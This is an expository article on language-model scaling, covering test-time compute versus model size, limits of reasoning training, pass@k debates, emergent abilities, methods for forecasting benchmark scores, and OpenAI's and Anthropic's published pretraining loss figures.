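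The best method depended on the problem's difficulty, which the team measured by how often the model solved it in 2,048 tries. Revision worked best on easy problems, where the first answer was usually close. Hard problems needed a mix of revisions and fresh attempts. Choosing the method by difficulty matched the results of the standard approach of sampling many answers and keeping the best, while using as little as a quarter of the compute. That figure excludes the compute used to estimate difficulty.

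The team then compared this model with one about 14 times larger that answered immediately. To give both the same total compute, they let the small model think longer by a factor of

k = M + 3(M − 1)/R

M is the ratio of model sizes, and R is the number of tokens the larger model will generate in its lifetime divided by the number of tokens in its pretraining. The factor of 3 arises because each token takes 6N operations in training and 2N in answering. With M = 14, k is about 260 for a lightly used model (R = 0.16), 63 when R = 0.79, and 16 for a heavily used one (R = 22). The more questions a model answers, the less extra thinking its smaller size allows for each one.

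With light use, the small model did better on the easy and medium problems and on some hard ones. The larger model was usually better on the hardest problems and under heavy use. Extra thinking barely helped with problems that the small model almost never solved. The test also favored the small model, because the larger one did no extra thinking and all its extra training compute went into parameters. Using some of that compute for more text would probably have lowered its loss further. The experiment did not test the 2023 conjecture, which was about a larger model that also reasons.

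In a later, more extreme case, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model beat a 405-billion-parameter one on MATH problems when the smaller model used the best search method. The best method varied with the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem. Such results are hard to extend to work that nobody can check step by step.

### The ceiling on reasoning training

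Most published training runs of this kind were too short to show what happens when a developer keeps going. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of GPU time on the question, including 100,000 on a single run. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, held back 1,000 of the problems, and measured every 100 steps what share of its answers to these were correct. Accuracy followed an S-shaped curve:

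R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is accuracy after training compute C, and R₀ is accuracy at the start. A is the ceiling that accuracy approaches as compute grows, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For the team's best recipe, B was about 2 in runs of 16,000 hours. With that value, a model has made 10% of its gain at a third of C_mid and 90% at three times C_mid, so 80% of the gain comes within about a ninefold increase in compute.

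Fitted to the first half of the 100,000-hour run, the curve closely predicted the rest. A developer can thus estimate the ceiling before reaching it. This matters because recipes that looked best after a short run sometimes had lower ceilings and fell behind later. The team tested many changes:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
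| Newer formulas for updating the parameters | Ceiling rose by a large margin |
| Maximum answer length raised from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| More problems in each batch | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| A larger base model | Much higher ceiling |
| Writing new answers without waiting for each update to finish | Faster, about the same ceiling |
| Different scaling of the advantages | About the same results |

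The arithmetic helped because the software that wrote the answers and the software that updated the parameters computed slightly different probabilities, and the update formula is sensitive to small differences. These ceilings apply to a particular recipe, and treating them as limits of the method can mislead. They also depend on the other choices in the recipe. When the team removed one improvement at a time from its final recipe, the speed changed more than the ceiling, which hardly moved.

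The larger base model was Meta's Llama 4 Scout, a mixture of experts with 17 billion active parameters. It outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth of the reasoning-training compute. This is direct evidence that a better base model makes reasoning training more effective, but it comes from only two models, which differ in design and pretraining as well as size. The curves predict performance on problems like those in the training set. Khatri and colleagues also saw gains on other tests but did not try to predict them.

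### Varying the base model and the reasoning training together

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, varied both halves of the conjecture in one controlled experiment. They used chess because ordinary language models would have cost too much. They pretrained networks of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. They then showed each network example chains of thought, made up of possible continuations, and trained it by reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, rewarding it only if it found every move of the solution. They ran this last stage with 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, using four model sizes.

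The results fit a formula that joins the two stages:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles solved on one try, L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters and T is the number of pretraining tokens. C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. f(L) is the score at C_ref, and g is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in C beyond C_ref.

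Networks with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Ranking the networks by pretraining loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by puzzles solved, with a correlation between 0.93 and 0.99. Networks that had seen more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning, as did larger networks, though the effect of size was weaker. If large language models behave similarly, combining a better base model with reasoning training yields more than the sum of their separate gains, because the better base improves more with each unit of reasoning training.

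For the 20-million-parameter network, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total grew. Starting reinforcement learning early from a weak network was not worthwhile. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size for reinforcement learning follows a power law in compute.

Shen and colleagues also tested their result on a one-billion-parameter language model, saving versions at 14 points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. After reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the versions with more pretraining again scored higher and improved faster. The test varied the amount of text but not the model's size. The largest chess pretraining run used 6.5e19 FLOP, about 300,000 times less than GPT-4, so applying the formula to today's models is a very long extrapolation. The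 formula also describes only the middle of the S-curve, before scores approach their ceiling.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

A model can score higher on a single try without having learned to solve anything new. Suppose it has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each try. Its chance of solving the problem at least once in 30 independent tries is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If reasoning training raises the chance per try to 80%, the single-try score rises eightfold, but the 30-try score can barely improve. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k tries pass@k, and they use it with large k to measure whether a model can solve a problem at all.

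*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests models on mathematics, programming and problems with images, before and after reasoning training. The trained models solved more problems when given one try. With tens or hundreds of tries, the models without this training (base models) caught up and then passed them on every benchmark. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 tries than its trained version did. In one of the team's own training runs, single-try accuracy on the training problems rose from 26% to 43% while the share solved within 256 tries fell.

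Their explanation is that training concentrates probability on chains of thought the base model could already write. The model then produces those chains more reliably, but others become so rare that it no longer solves some problems it used to solve occasionally. They found that the base model already assigned a fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, although they checked this on only two AIME problems.

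Luck seems to explain little of the result, although a model may guess the right number in hundreds of tries. The team read the chains of thought for the hardest elementary-level problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Programming tasks showed the same pattern, and a lucky guess is unlikely to pass every test of a program.

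The amount of training is a more serious limitation. The models had between 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and some had only short training runs. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would change the outcome.

Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for longer in an experiment called ProRL. According to Khatri and colleagues, this produced solution strategies beyond the original model's abilities. NVIDIA's report *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a similar run of about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems in five fields. Long runs tend to stall because the model's answers become too alike for it to learn from comparing them within each group. The penalty for drifting from the reference copy can also grow until it blocks further change. NVIDIA's team kept a small penalty but replaced the reference copy with a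 recent version of the model whenever progress stopped or scores fell. Average single-try scores improved by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

These averages show that reasoning training can keep helping for much longer than typical runs last. They don't settle the dispute, because both sides expect a higher score on one try. The starting model had also already learned from R1's chains of thought, and Yue and colleagues agree that such imitation, called distillation, can teach a model to solve new problems.

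Another proposed explanation is the drift penalty. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) argues that the penalty's usual form keeps a model within the range of its base model, and proposes a different form. This can be only part of the explanation, because Yue's team trained without the penalty and the base model still did better than the trained model when both had many tries. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, contrary to Yue, that a suitable training curriculum can take a model beyond its base.

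The chess experiment is the most detailed because the researchers could calculate the probability of every legal move before and after training. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the network's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves more often. These two effects partly cancel out, which is why the larger networks solved more puzzles on one try but hardly more within 16 tries. More pretraining was often a better way to raise the 16-try score than reinforcement learning.

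Both sides therefore seem to be partly right. The network could produce a move with a 2% probability, but a user who saw only one answer would almost never have got it. The practical value of extra tries depends on whether someone can recognize the right answer. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a version of o1 with extra training in programming scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI found that with 10,000 submissions per problem, the model would have scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. The contest's tests could identify correct programs, but few everyday tasks have such a check.

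### Ord's case that reasoning training scales poorly

Ord argued in late 2025 that most of the gains credited to reasoning training had come from longer thinking. He compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with an earlier model that was probably its base. At equal answer lengths, the reasoning model was only slightly better. Across three benchmarks, he attributed 63% to 92% of the gain to its ability to make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer. Ho and Berg of Epoch AI, whose data he used, had estimated about half. But they counted the reasoning model's ordinary answers as no extra thinking, even though these were twice as long as the base model's.

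He then estimated what further reasoning training would bring. On OpenAI's chart, the line for reasoning training is half as steep as the line for thinking time, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. A later OpenAI chart fits this. It shows accuracy on another version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% while reasoning-training compute grew 10,000 times, from early in o1's training to the end of o3's. Ord gives these approximate equivalents:

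| Gain | More thinking | More reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| From o1 to o3 at equal answer length | 3 times | 10 times |
| From 20% to 80% on a reasoning benchmark | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| One GPT generation, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

Early reasoning training used so little compute that developers could scale it up greatly without adding much to the total. If o1's total training compute was 1.01 times that of its base model, ten times as much reasoning training would have raised this only to 1.1 times. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. Once reasoning training uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by almost ten. (A later section covers how soon developers reach that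 point.) Ord concluded that most future gains from reasoning would have to come from longer answers, which take more compute every time someone uses the model.

The last row of the table has the weakest evidence. Ord cites Jones and Epoch AI for the claim that a hundredfold increase in training is equivalent to about a thousandfold increase in thinking. Jones gives a 15-fold increase in thinking for each tenfold increase in training, or 225-fold for a hundredfold increase. Applying Ord's rule to Jones's figure gives about 50,000 times as much reasoning training for one GPT generation, which is still a large increase but a twentieth of Ord's estimate. Neither estimate is reliable, because the evidence comes from a board game and a few charts from one company.

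How much of the improvement is credited to training and how much to thinking also depends partly on how the gains are counted. Ord agrees that long chains of thought are useful because of reasoning training. Extra answers helped o1 a lot but did little for GPT-4o, so a developer could not have skipped the training and relied on more thinking time instead.

A larger uncertainty is whether the slope stays the same. Ord's estimate assumes that developers keep scaling roughly the same method, but better recipes raised the ceiling in the runs by Khatri's team, and more pretraining made the slope steeper in the chess experiments. A developer who also improves the base model and the recipe should get more from each tenfold increase than Ord's table implies. On the other hand, an S-curve flattens near its ceiling, where even a millionfold increase would bring almost nothing.

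In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord argues that reasoning training scales poorly because it gives a model little information for the compute it uses. Late in pretraining, each token of text provides about 3 bits of information. In reasoning training, the model may write 10,000 tokens before it learns whether its answer was right, which provides at most one bit. On tasks that take a million tokens, that is at most a millionth of a bit per token. Ord estimates that reasoning training provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information than pretraining for the same compute. The bit counts are upper limits on what a model could learn, and one bit about success at a useful task may be more valuable than many bits about the wording of a forum comment. Partial credit for unfinished work could also provide more than one bit.

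If Ord is right, reasoning training should produce narrower gains than pretraining did. Pretraining covered thousands of subjects that no developer had in mind, and users of GPT-3 and GPT-4 kept finding abilities that OpenAI had not known about. Ord expects reasoning training to produce fewer such surprises and to improve models mostly in the fields that developers choose to train on. That would make it easier to predict which abilities will improve than it was for GPT-4.

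Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning training in one field improves performance in others. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning on mathematics improved other mathematical tasks but carried over very little to other fields. OpenAI's o1 scored higher than GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 subjects on MMLU, though its average score was only 91%, compared with 88% for GPT-4o. OpenAI has not said which subjects it used in o1's reasoning training, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement carried over from other fields.

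## Studies that try to predict abilities from scale

Because loss is an average, it can fall smoothly while a single ability appears abruptly. In the Anthropic paper *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) compared this to the weather, where a seasonal average is much easier to predict than a single day. Their clearest example was GPT-3's three-digit addition. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the problems right, the 13-billion-parameter version got 8%, and the full 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Someone who had tested only the small versions would have predicted that the larger ones would also score near zero.

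A forecaster can therefore be right about one aspect of a larger model and have no idea about another. Three questions need separate answers:

- How much will the score on an existing test rise?
- When will models start to succeed at a known task that they all now fail?
- Which abilities will appear that nobody has thought to test?

### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper lists dozens of cases in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose well above it. The thresholds differed between model families. GPT-3 began to do basic arithmetic at about 2e22 FLOP of training compute, while Google's LaMDA models needed about 1e23.

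A flat trend can be misleading, because scores may still rise at larger scales. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected the network's design and suggested training a model that reads text in both directions. Google then trained PaLM, which has the same basic design as GPT-3, with 540 billion parameters and about 2.5e24 FLOP, and the added scale was enough to raise the score above chance.

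Some techniques also help only above a certain scale. In the LaMDA family, asking for a chain of thought did not beat asking for the answer directly until training compute reached about 1e23 FLOP. At the time, then, the reasoning half of the 2023 conjecture held only for large base models. Wei and colleagues warned that better training data can lower such thresholds. NVIDIA's 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model is a later example of a lowered threshold.

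### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. An addition problem usually earns a point only if every digit is right. If errors are independent, then

accuracy ≈ p^L

where p is the probability of getting one token right and L is the number of tokens in the answer. Suppose that each answer in GPT-3's addition test has three digits and each digit is one token. Scores of 1%, 8% and 80% then correspond to getting about 22%, 43% and 93% of the digits right. The sudden jump becomes a fairly steady climb. Errors are not really independent, so these are rough figures.

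The Stanford team tested the idea on GPT-3 and its successors with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also generated many more test questions, because a model that is right once in a thousand tries will usually score zero on a test of 100. On the larger test, even the small models did better than chance.

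They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of its claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, which give a point only for an exact match or for choosing the right option. This share is weak evidence by itself, since those are natural ways to score such tasks. Stronger evidence came from rescoring the same LaMDA outputs with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the model's probabilities. LaMDA's jumps on several multiple-choice tasks then disappeared.

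The jump in scores still matters even if another measure improves smoothly, because someone who needs a correct total can't use a sum with one wrong digit. A smooth measure also doesn't automatically make the jump predictable. Wei and colleagues had already found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved while the scores were still near chance, but they couldn't predict from this the model size at which the scores would start to rise.

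### Jumps that remain under smoother scoring

If scoring explained every jump in ability, the jumps should all disappear under a continuous measure. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, using more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters, all trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They related scores on 12 tests to each model's loss instead of its size. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

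On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2. For the two exams, the team also measured the probability the models gave to the correct option, which is continuous, and still found a jump.

The Brier score, where lower is better, did start to improve earlier. But a better score need not mean a better grasp of the task, as Du's team also pointed out. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random with full confidence averages 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, so a model can improve its score without learning anything about the subject.

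The threshold itself has thinner support than the number of models suggests. The 28 smaller models never got clearly past it, so the evidence for what happens below a loss of 2.2 comes from three large runs. The figure also applies only to that mixture of text. (OpenAI has linked abilities to loss levels in its own records, which the next section covers.)

Other evidence supports this. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small networks that were trained to add numbers and differed only in the random seed, which sets details such as the starting parameters. Their results fell into two clusters, even under a continuous measure of error. If large models behave this way near a threshold, two models of the same size could differ in whether they have the ability at all. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes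 in several continuous measures at once, including the length of the words a model writes.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, also found that jumps on MMLU and on a test of common sense remain under continuous scoring. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all. That seems right, because all-or-nothing scoring accounts well for jumps in arithmetic, where an answer has several parts, but less well for jumps on exams, where an answer has only one.

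### Small errors over long tasks

The formula for answers with many tokens also applies to tasks with many steps. If a model does each step correctly with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, it completes t steps with probability p^t. The model would complete a 100-step task 37% of the time at 99% accuracy per step, and 90% of the time at 99.9%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned this around to ask how long a task a model can complete with a given success rate s:

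H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Success on 100 steps | Steps completed with 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | about 690 |
| 99.99% | 99% | about 6,900 |

Between the second and third rows, the score on a test of single steps would rise by less than one point, while the length of task grows tenfold. Small improvements in a base model could therefore matter a great deal for long tasks, even when short tests make progress look slow.

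To check this, the team designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. Each prompt listed common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The team tested models from two families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without a chain of thought.

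All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but the larger ones stayed accurate for many more turns. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far, so its accuracy was dropping as the task went on.

The models' own mistakes were part of the cause. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors later. Making the models larger did not fix this, even above 200 billion parameters, but reasoning training did. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate after a record full of errors as after a clean one.

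Chain-of-thought reasoning also greatly increased how many steps a model could do in one reply. Without it, none of the large models tested could reliably add more than six numbers at once. With it, and with a required accuracy of 80%, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one error in every 10,000 steps.

This is unusually clear evidence that size and reasoning help in different ways, but the task is artificial. Every step is equally easy, and a program could do the sums. In real work, a model can often notice and fix a mistake, which makes the formula too pessimistic. A project may also contain a step that the model cannot do at all, in which case better reliability on the other steps will not help.

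### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI recorded a forecast of how well it would do on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in Python. The forecast used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and this curve:

−mean(ln(pass rate)) = a · C^(−k)

C is training compute, a and k are fitted constants, and the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. Because of the logarithm, a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%, so the curve can show progress in small models that rarely succeed, long before a user would notice any.

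OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published a chart only for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

The method succeeded over a thousandfold increase in compute, but it works only for problems that every model in the comparison solves at least once, given enough attempts. OpenAI could forecast how reliably GPT-4 would solve problems that smaller models already solved occasionally. The forecast did not cover problems that the smaller models never solved, which is where a new ability would appear.

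In a second test case, GPT-4 did well on a task where accuracy had fallen as models grew. The task, called hindsight neglect, came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. It describes a bet and its result and asks whether taking the bet was a good decision. Suppose a player has a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5, takes the bet and happens to win. The decision was still bad, but a model can go wrong by judging it from the result. Extrapolating from the earlier results would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would do even worse than the models before it.

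### Forecasting scores from other models

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta predicted the score of its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. The team first fitted a line relating training compute to how improbable the models rated the correct answers, on average. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that improbability to the share of questions answered correctly. The first step used only models trained with up to 1e22 FLOP, while the largest model was trained with 3.8e25. The forecast was slightly too low.

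The second step needed Meta's older Llama 2 models, which were trained with more compute than the small runs, to draw the upper part of the S-curve. That part could not have been drawn without models that scored above chance. ARC Challenge was also an easy benchmark to predict, since GPT-4 had already scored 96% on it. Near the top of an S-curve, even a sizable error in the first step barely changes the predicted score.

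Researchers at Apple doubt that the intermediate step is worth having, because errors in the two fits can add up. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, went directly from compute to score:

−ln(Q) = A / C^α

Q is the score, rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect result is 1, and A and α are fitted separately for each test. Suppose −ln(Q) halves each time compute increases tenfold. A model scoring 50% would then reach 71% with ten times the compute and 84% with a hundred times. With ten, a hundred and a thousand times less compute, it would score 25%, 6% and 0.4%. The smooth formula thus produces scores that stay near zero over a wide range of compute and then rise quickly.

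The team fitted this curve on 12 tests and predicted the scores of larger models to within 2 percentage points on average. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K. But the larger models used at most 6.7 times as much compute, a far shorter extrapolation than OpenAI's or Meta's. The team also excluded runs that scored within 5 points of chance. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes another direct law that also works only once scores are above chance.

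Both approaches require a developer to train many models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead collected the scores of 77 existing base models on eight standard tests. Three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation in scores, and the first, a kind of general ability, captured nearly 80% alone. Within each family of models, these numbers rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. The researchers then fitted an S-curve to predict a model's score on a harder task from its three numbers.

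Because so many models were available, the researchers could see the curve in detail, while earlier studies had only a few points. They fitted the curve to weaker models and used it to predict how stronger ones would do on four tasks from Wei's list, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. The forecasts were close, even when the weaker models did only slightly better than chance. The researchers published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, and the predictions were again good.

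Using results from models weaker than GPT-3.5, the same method predicted GPT-4's scores on two sets of agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions. This is encouraging, but each test checked the predictions against only one or two models. The method also needs a model's scores on ordinary tests as input, so forecasting a model that does not exist yet requires first guessing how efficiently its developer will turn compute into those scores.

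### Bringing a later ability forward

Fitting any of these curves requires some models that score above chance. Snell and colleagues tried to predict when an ability will appear while every available model still fails. They fine-tuned models, which means training them further on examples of one task. A fine-tuned model starts to succeed at a higher loss than an untuned one, so the ability appears in weaker models. Fine-tuning on more examples raises that loss further.

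They described the score as a flat line with a bend:

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the pretraining loss, B is the score at chance, A is the slope after the bend and E is the loss at which the ability appears. The team fine-tuned models on different numbers of examples and found how E depended on that number. They then extended the trend down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt to estimate when models will succeed without fine-tuning.

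On four tests where the answer was already known, including MMLU and GSM8K, the estimates were within 0.1 of the true loss. In some cases, the method worked with a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared. An error of 0.1 is tolerable for small models, whose loss falls quickly, but it would be serious near GPT-4's scale. In the earlier worked example, a hundredfold increase in compute lowered the loss by only 0.07.

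| Method | What it predicts | Longest extrapolation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: pass-rate curve | Score on a known test | 1,000 times the compute | Accurate, but too high for the easiest problems |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*: two steps | Score on a known test | About 3,800 times | Slightly too low |
| Krajewski and colleagues: direct curve | Score on a known test | 6.7 times | Off by 2 points on average |
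| Ruan and colleagues: patterns across models | Score on a known test, and the climb once it has begun | About 450 times | Close on four tasks once thought unpredictable |
| Snell and colleagues: fine-tuning | When a known ability will appear | Up to 4 times | Within 0.1 in loss |

### Tests that resist prediction

Published successes may make performance on specific tasks look more predictable than it is. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear trend, or showed no trend.

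Some of the disagreement is about what counts as predictable. Lourie's team looked for a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so a task on which performance rose suddenly did not count as predictable. Ruan's and Krajewski's teams fitted S-curves, which can describe such a rise. An S-curve would not fit a task on which performance falls and then rises as models get larger.

Results also depend on how a study is set up. On a common-sense test, scores rose and fell in one collection of models but improved steadily in another, where the questions had a different number of options. Changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training sets looked better. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) is more hopeful, reporting that loss tracks ability well across model sizes and designs if the training text stays the same. However, developers rarely keep it the same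 from one generation of models to the next.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies a reason why multiple-choice scores are especially hard to predict from scale. The researchers followed individual questions through each stage of scoring, using five model families and 12 tests. The probability that models gave to the correct answer rose reliably with compute, but the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. For example, if a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 2% to 3% but that of a wrong answer from 1% to 4%, it now gets the question wrong.

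On ARC Challenge, the probability a model gave the correct answer tracked compute closely for about 90% of questions. That share fell to 40% when the team compared this probability with those of the other options, and it fell further when they scored each question as right or wrong. Using the Brier score did not solve the problem. Meta's accurate forecast for the same test does not contradict this, because Meta predicted the average over all the questions, which is easier to predict than results on individual questions.

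### Forecasts for reasoning models

Researchers developed most of these methods on base models, and the evidence on how well they predict gains from reasoning is less complete. Ruan and colleagues used weak models to predict how much chain-of-thought prompting would help stronger ones on GSM8K. They found that the benefit of this prompting grew with scale, and faster than the benefit of taking a majority vote among several answers. Their study did not cover the effects of training models to reason.

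Krajewski and colleagues extended their law to repeated attempts at programming problems. On HumanEval, it predicted the chance of at least one success to within 3 points on average, and extra attempts helped models trained with more compute more. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) is about using a small model as a stand-in for a larger one. Khatri's curves for reasoning training apply only to problems like those in the training set.

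Reasoning training may also weaken forecasts that rely on patterns across older models. Ruan's method works because scores on different tests tend to rise together. A developer who chooses which subjects to train on can change that pattern, and o1 improved on GPT-4o far more in physics than in biology. Of the studies covered so far, only one combined pretraining and reasoning training in a single fitted formula, and it tested only chess.

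### Abilities nobody has listed

Every method above starts with a task that someone has already chosen. Snell's needs examples for fine-tuning, and the others need a test with scores. None can predict which abilities will appear that nobody has thought to test, which was the most puzzling part of the 2023 conjecture.

Ganguli and colleagues explained why a model's abilities are hard to identify even after training. A language model accepts any text, so an ability can go unnoticed until someone happens to write a prompt that brings it out. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found they could get it to discuss almost anything. In the team's own experiment, larger models were better at recommending products or films, although they had seen very little training data for that purpose.

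Wei and colleagues noted that BIG-Bench contained dozens of tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance, and suggested these tasks as candidates for future abilities. They could not predict which abilities would appear first or how large a model each would need.

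## Loss records published by OpenAI and Anthropic

Several of the methods above predict abilities from a model's pretraining loss, which the leading companies kept secret for years. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published its loss figures, going back to GPT-3.5, in an essay by Jakub Pachocki. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes Anthropic's loss curve.

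Pachocki and Kaplan were arguing about safety policy. Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits, based partly on loss, that none of them will cross until they can monitor more capable models. Kaplan thinks loss is a poor basis for a limit. Their figures also help distinguish the gains from a better base model from those due to reasoning training.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI measures log-perplexity, the loss defined earlier, on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. Pachocki chose code because OpenAI now relies most on its code loss to judge pretraining. He admits that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data.

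His essay gives rounded values, and *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, gives more exact ones for the newer models. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4's perplexity is e^0.91, or 2.48, and GPT-6.2 Astra's is e^0.761, or 2.14. The last column shows the geometric mean of the probabilities each model gave to the correct next token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
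|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 47% |
| OpenAI's unreleased model of November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | 48% |

The rise from 40% to 47% is per token, and these probabilities multiply over a longer text. GPT-6.2 would give the exact wording of a typical 100-token passage a probability about 3 million times higher than GPT-4 would (e^(100 × 0.149)).

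The loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and then by less than 0.01 over the next two years, to 0.902 for the reasoning model o3. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz of the newsletter thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on the chart, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work after pretraining, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, in early 2026.

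### Abilities at each level of loss

Pachocki links levels of loss to abilities. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation and became the basis of the first ChatGPT. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could use a chain of thought productively, which gave OpenAI the idea of training that ability further and led to its reasoning models. Models with a loss below 0.8 became far more capable in cybersecurity and mathematics, and one at about 0.76 started solving open mathematical problems.

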